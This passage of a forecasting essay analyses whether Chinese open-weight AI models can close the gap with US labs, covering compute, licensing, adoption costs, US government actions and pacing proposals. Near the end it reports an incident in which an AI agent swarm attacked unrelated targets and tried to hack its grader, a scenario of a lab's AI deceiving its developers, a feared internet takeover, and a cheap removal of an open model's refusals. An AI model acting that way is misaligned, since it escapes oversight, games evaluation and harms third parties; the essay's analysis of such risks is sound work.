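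The compute figures are a bigger problem. Epoch labels its estimate for Kimi K2.5 "likely" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative". If the first is right to within a factor of 2 and the second to within a factor of 3, which may be optimistic, the true ratio between them could be anywhere from 2 to 70. General progress could then explain anything from an eighth of the saving to all of it. Both figures also leave out the experiments before the final run, which may have used more compute than the run itself.

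OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is a more useful comparison. OpenAI trained it with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, not much less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and released it two days before GPT-5. OpenAI had full access to its own methods and best models, yet gpt-oss-120b scored 141. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 7 points higher. OpenAI may not have been trying to make its model as strong as possible, but the difference suggests that a leader's secrets alone would not have been enough to produce Kimi K2.5.

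### Can a copier pass the leader?

A lab that only copies can at best match what the leader has already shown, and the leader keeps improving while the copier trains its model. Epoch AI considers several ways a lab with less compute could keep up, but only developing better algorithms and data faster than its rivals could put it ahead. Epoch AI also reports that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the US, which is consistent with this argument.

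One reply is that serious followers do more than copy. A model that starts from a leader's answers can go beyond them through reinforcement learning, at least where a program can check the results. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Claude Fable 5.1 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. If a training run takes about three months, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, must have begun before it could study Fable 5.1, though it could have added some of that model's outputs late in training.

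Copying could also help a follower take the lead, by saving money for original research and keeping it close enough for one breakthrough to put it ahead. But leaders can copy the breakthrough, especially if the follower publishes it. Copying already goes from China to the US. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. To take the lead, a follower would need either a breakthrough it could keep secret or enough compute to exploit one before the leaders did.

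A follower could also catch up if the leader stopped making progress. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab produces a new kind of model, then others work out how it did so and catch up. If the leaders ran out of new kinds of model, copying alone would eventually close the gap. A follower that had stayed close would also be well placed if its chip supply improved or a leader ran short of money.

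The argument that copiers can't pass the leader counts mainly against a Chinese lab taking first place with a closed model. Question B only requires open-weight models to come within 4 ECI points. A pure copier three months behind could narrowly meet that threshold at the slower pace of progress before mid-2026. At the faster pace since then, it would fall well short, so open-weight developers would need substantial advances of their own.

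## Judging whether weights will still be released and used

Open-weight developers can meet the 4-point rule for Question B only if at least one of them is still releasing the weights of its best model in 2036. They release weights because it makes money or because someone else covers the losses, and in 2026 several of them began adding conditions to their releases. Market share doesn't count under the rule, but users still matter indirectly because their spending helps pay for the next training run.

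### Why companies give models away

One reason to release weights is to attract software developers. By March 2026, people had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to Hugging Face data cited by Xinhua. Companies that have built software around one model family may look first at that family's next version. If the company that made the model also rents out computers, as Alibaba and Amazon do, it can earn money from customers who run the free model on them.

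Moonshot is short of chips, so it benefits when other companies host its models. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, reports that at least ten companies offer Kimi K3, many on their own infrastructure, so Moonshot doesn't pay to run it there. Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing deals with some smaller platforms and has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from Kimi K3. The talks with those three were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed which revenue would count or how to audit it.

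Free weights also push down rivals' prices, because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still cost 60 percent less per task and scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, compares this with China's cheap solar panels and electric cars, but notes that those factories stayed in China, whereas much of what people learn by adapting an open model stays with them. A price war may therefore hurt closed labs without helping the developer that started it very much.

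The Chinese government has its own reasons for supporting open models. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing wants cheap, open models to export, because the leading AI power may not be the one with the best model. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee wrote that China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading developers sustain heavy losses. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal work, so they have a reason to stress Beijing's role. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists five possible explanations, which can all be true at once. The simplest is that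 Chinese models cost far less to train than American ones.

Governments and companies outside the US and China like open weights because nobody can switch them off from abroad. Singapore's national AI program built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia chose DeepSeek for its sovereign AI system. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. This demand could keep a company such as France's Mistral publishing weights even if its models never lead. Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, according to Özcan and colleagues. The code concentrates on safeguards before release because models are hard to monitor afterwards.

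### Why they might stop

Giving away a model becomes harder to justify as training costs rise. At the chip prices used earlier, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million, which is cheap for marketing, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would cost $1.4 billion. If Moonshot's only income from such a model were a 30 percent royalty, hosts would have to sell about $4.7 billion of service for Moonshot to recover the cost of that run. By comparison, SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model usage, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

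Developers have responded by trying to charge the biggest users. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. All their revenue counts, not just what they earn from Kimi, so a large cloud company needs an agreement as soon as it starts selling access to Kimi K3. Companies that use the model internally are exempt.

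In August 2026, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, within a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It attached conditions for large commercial users, and TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) describes a plan to take a share of their revenue. Three months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

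MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model but loosened its terms for M3, asking only companies with revenue above $20 million to negotiate. DeepSeek and Z.ai still publish models under the permissive MIT licence and have instead raised the prices of their own services. DeepSeek increased its peak-hour price for V4-Pro by 350 percent. Z.ai raised prices by 83 percent in early 2026, and its usage still grew by 400 percent, 虎嗅网 reports. At least some open-weight developers can therefore charge more even though customers could download the model and run it themselves.

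These licence terms don't affect Question B, because anyone can still download the models. The open-weight scenario would survive even if every Chinese developer adopted terms like Moonshot's. But if they all closed their weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, it would depend on American and European developers.

Misuse is another reason to stop releasing weights. The House chairmen said it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They also cited public reports that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests a compromise in which developers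 keep publishing general models but leave out the most dangerous skills.

The Chinese government could also change its mind. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and so far they have been wrong. That is some evidence against a crackdown soon, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would do with a model that could disable a power grid.

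### American releases and shared risks

US companies have been publishing the weights of more models, though usually not their best ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 9 ECI points below GPT-5, and Meta has published Muse Spark Open but not Muse Wonder. Meta has also released Muse Glimmer, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives it as an example of a model small enough for a personal device. Amazon has published Ergo. Thinking Machines uses Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so American developers would also lose something if Chinese releases stopped.

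One willing developer is enough for the 4-point rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers could build a model near the frontier in 2036, four in China and two in the US, and each has a 30 percent chance of publishing it. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. But a forecaster who simply counts developers will be too confident, because the four Chinese companies answer to one government. If there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing bans such releases, the overall chance falls to 73 percent, because a ban would leave only the two US companies.

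Partial closure may be more likely than a complete stop. A developer could sell access to its best model for a year before publishing the weights, or publish only smaller models. It could still claim to support open weights, but neither approach would do much to meet the 4-point rule. The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights is therefore worth tracking. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

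### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of open-weight models' popularity range from 4 percent to 78 percent. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a year of traffic on its marketplace. Mozilla's July report combines OpenRouter data with a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week of November 23 | 78% open-weight | All text going into and out of models on one marketplace |
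| Spending on OpenRouter | Just over 25% open-weight | What customers there pay, whoever hosts the model |
| Hugging Face downloads over a year | 41% Chinese | Downloads of models of every size, whether or not anyone uses them |
| Use in production, May 2026 | 51% of developers who use open models; 63% of those who use closed ones | Survey answers, regardless of how much each developer uses the model |
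| Revenue, in Mozilla's July report | 4% open | Money, so it misses use that nobody pays a developer for |

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose over a year from 31 percent. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026), a Chinese news article on OpenRouter's figures, reports that seven Chinese developers accounted for 87 percent of open-weight tokens in the last eight weeks of the period. Multiplying that figure by the open-weight share of all tokens gives those developers roughly two-thirds of OpenRouter's total, about the same as the Chinese share of around 66 percent in July 2026.

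One very cheap model can change that figure a lot. In the week ending November 22, a single version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 31 percent. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) also notes that OpenRouter's data exclude traffic on developers' own services, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. The data therefore leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude.

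Token counts also exaggerate the importance of AI agents, because agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, and this text is counted each time. In November, accounts that behaved like agents used 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21 percent of its requests.

Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly and a tiny model counts as much as a huge one. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models, which is more than one for every person on Earth. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that some of Hugging Face's ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others.

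The gap between open and closed models in production use is narrower than the survey's headline figures suggest. SlashData found that 79 percent of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Multiplying these figures by the shares in the table gives about 40 percent with an open model in production and 45 percent with a closed one. Closed models have a much bigger advantage in large enterprises, where 73 percent of developers who use them have put one into production, compared with 57 percent for open models. SlashData attributes the gap to a lack of infrastructure for deploying, scaling and maintaining open models.

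Spending figures miss much of companies' use of open-weight models. The House chairmen's case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Qwen on US servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid any Chinese developer. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base.

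DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, but their combined computing and operating costs could have been as low as $125,000, because it counted any family that cost at least $5,000. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. That weakens both the chairmen's warning about dependence and the argument that free weights win loyal customers.

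### When the cheaper model wins

A cheap model that fails more often can cost more overall. If a model costs *c* per attempt, succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs *F* to put right, the expected cost of a task is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

The cheaper model wins if *F* is less than the difference in price divided by the difference in success rates.

Kimi K3 costs about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the best open model in Mozilla's September update was two index points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of the price. If Kimi K3 also costs 30 percent as much as Fable 5, then Fable 5 costs about $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

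On OpenRouter, the average agent conversation in October had 112 turns and the average agent request had 86,200 tokens, so a long job might use about 10 million tokens. Input that the host has stored from earlier steps costs about an eighth as much as new input on OpenRouter. If the job used 9 million tokens of stored input, 900,000 of new input and 100,000 of output, each attempt would cost $7.58 with Kimi K3 and $25.25 with Fable 5.

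The example takes its success rates from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents. According to Carey in *Mozilla Report*, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent and the best open model at the time scored 67.9 percent. That gap is realistic for difficult work, though these aren't scores for Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Dividing the $17.67 price difference by the 15.5-point gap gives a break-even failure cost of $114, or a little over an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

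The table also includes a customer message with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long coding job; automatic tests catch failures and the model tries again | $11.16 | $30.28 |
| Same job; an engineer spends three hours fixing each failure | $103.88 | $75.05 |
| Customer message; both models do equally well | 1.7 cents | 5.5 cents |
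| Customer message; 6% of Kimi's and 5% of Fable's need a $5 handover to staff | 31.7 cents | 30.5 cents |

The first row assumes that repeated attempts are independent. If Kimi K3 can't do some of the jobs, trying again won't help. The last row shows that a gap of one percentage point can cancel a large price advantage even on easy work. A company can often close such a gap by training an open model on its own data. Many companies would also compare Kimi K3 with a cheap closed model instead of Fable 5.

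Running the model privately adds a fixed cost. Kimi K3's compressed weights would fit on three servers with eight H100 chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers would cost $1,152 a day, enough to buy 152 of the long jobs from Moonshot's own service. Adding one engineer at $200,000 a year raises the break-even point to about 224 jobs a day, assuming the servers could keep up. A company with less work than that would save money by paying a host, but it might still run the model itself if it needs to keep its data private.

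The lag matters less as a task gets easier for both models. If the gap in success rates on the coding job fell from 15.5 points to 3, the break-even failure cost would rise from $114 to $589, and the cheaper model would be the better value even when failures took most of a day to fix. So work that has only just become possible starts with the closed labs and tends to move to open-weight models once it is established.

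### Most of the usage, a minority of the money

A company can save money by using both open and closed models. Suppose it tries the open model Kimi K3 on every coding job, checks the results with automatic tests, and sends only the failures to the closed model Fable 5. The average job would cost $15.68, compared with $25.25 using Fable 5 alone. Kimi K3 would process 76 percent of the tokens, but Fable 5 would account for 52 percent of the spending. If Kimi K3 cost a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, Fable 5's share of spending would rise to 76 percent.

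OpenRouter's figures look very similar. Closed models handle 22 percent of the tokens there but make up nearly three-quarters of the spending, so their users pay about ten times as much per token on average as users of open models. In software implementation, the largest category by spending, Claude Opus 5.5 accounts for 22 percent of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10.1 percent, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

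Closed labs' sales have grown even as open models have taken a larger share of usage. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026. Even if closed models had taken every dollar in January, their sales would have grown about sixfold. The average price per token fell by 84 percent over the same period. OpenRouter attributes 33 percent of that fall to reusing stored input and only 28 percent to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models.

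Open-weight developers share their small portion of the revenue with the companies that host their models, and they miss out on some revenue because users such as Airbnb run the weights themselves. The developers therefore have less money to train the next model unless investors, governments or another line of business make up the difference.

*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) warns that America's best models could become expensive niche products. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, CSIS, 2026) similarly suggests that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. So far the closed labs have lost much more of their share of usage than of revenue, and a niche business selling expensive models can still fund large chip purchases if it keeps growing.

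Total spending has to keep growing, because prices for any fixed level of ability fall quickly. Mozilla found that running a model of GPT-4's standard cost $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 three years earlier, a fall of about 73 percent a year. Closed labs can keep their prices up only by offering abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. Since early October, weekly spending on OpenRouter has not kept pace with token use. If total spending stalled and closed models' share of it fell below half, closed labs would find it much harder to pay for the compute that keeps them ahead.

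## Allowing for government action

In June 2026, a directive from the US Commerce Department took two of the world's best models offline, one of them for 19 days. Nobody could have predicted that from estimates of chips, copying or prices. Forecasters can account for such decisions by listing the actions governments could take, then judging which of the six cells each action favours, how likely it is and how long it would last.

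| Action | What it favours | How likely by 2036 | How lasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government review before release | US labs if the review is short, open-weight models if it is long and foreign developers avoid it | Already happening in the US | Weak without a law |
| Ban on publishing frontier weights | US labs, or another holder if a Chinese closed model is ahead | Possible, especially after serious harm | Long, though earlier releases stay in circulation |
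| Ban on Chinese models in US government work | No cell directly | Likely | Long |
| Public support for American open-weight models | Open-weight models | Likely in some form | Depends on budgets |
| State-run project | Another holder, probably with superintelligence | Unlikely without a crisis | Long |
| Agreement to slow development | No superintelligence, and a smaller gap if only the leaders slow down | Voluntary limits likely, a binding deal with China unlikely | Short unless each side can check the other |

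### The June order and the withdrawn models

The Trump administration revoked President Biden's AI executive order on its first day and resisted new rules after that. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the administration changed course because new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but held off because of concerns about US competitiveness. He signed a revised version, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2.

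Under the order, developers can voluntarily submit their most advanced models for federal review 30 days before release. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required licences or permits without authority from an existing or new law.

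Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given a detailed written explanation of its position.

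Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5, for a group of US organisations with separate government approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that his department had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

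Under government pressure, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that federal officials had vetted. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. That seems right, because although no law requires a lab to ask permission, one that has watched a competitor's product disappear will probably ask. Outsiders can't check the terms because the government has withheld all 60 pages of records it found in response to a lawsuit, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny.

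Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and raises the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that security worries also mattered. If personal disputes influence these decisions, they are more likely to change which US company leads than to put another country ahead.

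A system that depends on presidential discretion may not last until 2036, because new presidential terms begin in 2029 and 2033. If it had a 60 percent chance of surviving each one (an invented figure), its chance of surviving both would be 36 percent. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, and later presidents will still have the export control power even if they drop the review.

### What a delay does to the gap

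Prerelease review can affect Question B even if it never blocks a model. It delays when outsiders can test closed models, while a Chinese developer outside the system can publish weights at any time. If closed models improve by *p* ECI points a year, a delay of *d* days lowers the best available closed score by about *p* × *d*/365.

Starting from a gap of 8 points, the two review periods would have these effects:

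| Pace of closed models | No delay | 30 days | 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 points a year | 8.0 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 27 points a year | 8.0 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

At the faster pace, the 90-day review in the draft order could have brought open-weight models within the 4-point threshold, but the 30-day review would not. These are upper estimates, because labs already hold models back for months and a review can take place during that wait. A delay also keeps the model away from rivals who want to distil it. If superintelligence exists, private models count under the rules, so delaying a release would not affect the result.

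A withdrawal like June's could also distort the measurement if it fell on one of the six month-ends in 2036. Averaging the six readings limits the distortion, so a withdrawal that cut the gap by 9 points at one month-end would lower the average by 1.5 points.

Neither kind of intervention would make Anthropic a state project under Question B, because the Commerce Department controlled access to Anthropic's models but not what the company trained.

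### The September Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, alongside executives from six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor to assess it, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

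The companies agreed on deadlines in December. By the end of the month, they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

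The Accord will probably have little direct effect on either question. It doesn't limit how capable a model can become or stop anyone publishing weights, and neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer has signed it. It could matter more if Congress later made its controls compulsory, a possibility the signatories left open. Trump's AI task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The headline suggests that the White House isn't planning new legal requirements.

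### Open weights and Chinese models

The Commerce Department could make Fable 5 unavailable only because Anthropic ran it. With an open-weight model, governments have to act before the release, and the US has no direct authority over a Chinese company's decision to publish one. Strict US controls may therefore restrict closed American models more than the open-weight models that are hardest to contain.

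The House chairmen's November report contains 12 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny, one would bar Chinese models from federal agencies and their contractors' government work, with limited exceptions, and from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists others, including an American open-weight initiative and a standard for tracing where models come from.

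A ban on government use wouldn't change the answer to Question B, because the weights of Chinese models would still be available to download. It would also cost Chinese developers little revenue, since even Airbnb and DoorDash, which use their models heavily, pay them nothing.

The American initiative could matter more, and would help the open-weight scenario if public money brought an American model within 4 points of the leader. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with similar aims, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Two senior House Republicans have also urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

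Governments can take years to restrict foreign technology. A House committee warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Once restrictions exist, few politicians gain anything by lifting them.

China has more power over the open-weight scenario because its companies publish the best open weights. Its government supports open releases for now. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", in which foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology. If that is the aim, Beijing will have less reason to keep the best weights free once those users are dependent. A Chinese ban on open releases would help US labs if they were still ahead, but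 it would help a Chinese lab if that lab had a better closed model.

### The argument for slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

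He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do even if other labs did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

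In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two would be very useful now.

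*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a more drastic course in an alternative ending. After evidence that the leading lab's AI is deceiving its developers, an oversight committee slows the lab's work. The president uses emergency powers to transfer rivals' computing capacity to the lab, raising its share of the world's AI compute from about 20 percent to 50 percent. The US and China later reach a deal. The AI Futures Project doesn't endorse every decision in that ending, but the scenario shows how a slowdown and a state-run project could happen together. If the government also directed training and access, the answer to Question B would be *another holder*, even though an American company had built the AI.

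Forecasters should decide in advance whether a legal limit on how fast labs can develop AI counts as government direction. The simplest rule is to count an order telling one lab what to build, but not a limit that applies to every lab.

### Three objections

Critics of slowing down worry most about rivals. RANE warned that even the limits the US imposed in June could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. If US labs halved their pace from 27 points a year to 13.5 while open-weight developers continued at 27, an 8-point gap would shrink to 4 points in under four months and close in just over seven.

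Followers who depend on copying would also slow down. If the leaders halved their pace and these followers stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would settle at about 4 points, because each month of lag would equal half as many points. So the objection is strongest for rivals that can make progress by themselves. Amodei says coordinated pacing could preserve the US lead, and he wants to keep export controls on chips to help preserve it. But even if the lead stayed the same in months, open-weight models could reach near parity under Question B.

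Others suspect that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing can shut out new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Their support makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic alone, but the plan could still favour large companies over new ones.

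Verification is the hardest problem. Embedded evaluators could see training methods and research that a company would never publish, and banks already accept supervisors who work alongside their staff. But China and the US would each have to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres relatively easily, but they could miss a better algorithm, which may fit on a page and require no extra chips. Even Anthropic's openness has limits. Bot Mutiny notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

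### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to the US in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

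A hotline can help each government learn of an accident before mistaking it for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. Forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance of a binding slowdown only if the two governments agree on a measurable limit and a way to check compliance.

### Policy reacts to the forecast

Forecasts should allow for policy to change in response to the events being forecast. The government blocked a commercial model in June 2026, though a forecaster relying on the administration's stated policy that January would have given this almost no chance of happening that year. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a better prediction, made when Trump signed the June order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. The Commerce Department acted ten days after the signing.

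Advances in AI can push governments toward stricter or looser controls. Dangerous abilities in new models led to the June order, but fear of losing to China delayed it. A very capable model from a US lab might lead to strict controls if the lab has a large lead, but looser ones if the race is close.

These responses also make it harder to tell whether a policy works. According to Asia Society's essay, China narrowed the gap while the US was adding controls. That could happen even if each control helps, because Washington may be adding controls in response to the narrowing gap.

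To see how much this can matter, suppose there is a 35 percent chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 40 percent chance that the US and China both ban the publication of frontier weights. Suppose also that no developer publishes a model near the frontier under a ban, and that without one there is an 88 percent chance that at least one does, as in the earlier example with six developers. In the first column of results below, the ban is equally likely with or without superintelligence. In the second, its chance is 70 percent with superintelligence and 24 percent without, so the overall chance is still 40 percent.

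| Outcome | Fixed policy | Responsive policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence, and someone publishes a model near the frontier | 19% | 9% |
| No superintelligence, and someone publishes a model near the frontier | 34% | 44% |
| Total chance of publication | 53% | 53% |

The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. The total stays the same, while the chance of publication alongside superintelligence falls by half. Someone who asked only whether open releases would continue would miss this change.

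Forecasters can avoid the error by estimating the chance of each policy separately for each situation that might provoke it. For example, they could estimate how likely Beijing is to ban open releases if a downloadable model disables a power grid, and how likely a ban is without such an attack. They then need to estimate the chance of an attack, which depends partly on how quickly AI improves.

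## Forecasting superintelligence from AI-run research

AI labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If the models speed up that work, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. Forecasts of superintelligence by 2036 depend mostly on how strong this feedback loop is. With a weak loop, progress is faster but steady, while with a strong one it keeps accelerating even if a lab adds no people or chips.

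### When the loop feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the loop as three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

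(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. It sets the effect of algorithms on capability, measured in ECI points, at 6.5. For the product to reach 1, each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The paper roughly estimates that each point has raised effort by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6.

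If each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, an initial gain of 1 percent is followed by gains of 0.6 percent, 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. AI help makes progress faster in this case, but the further gains shrink toward zero. If each gain led to another 1.1 times as large, the gains would keep growing.

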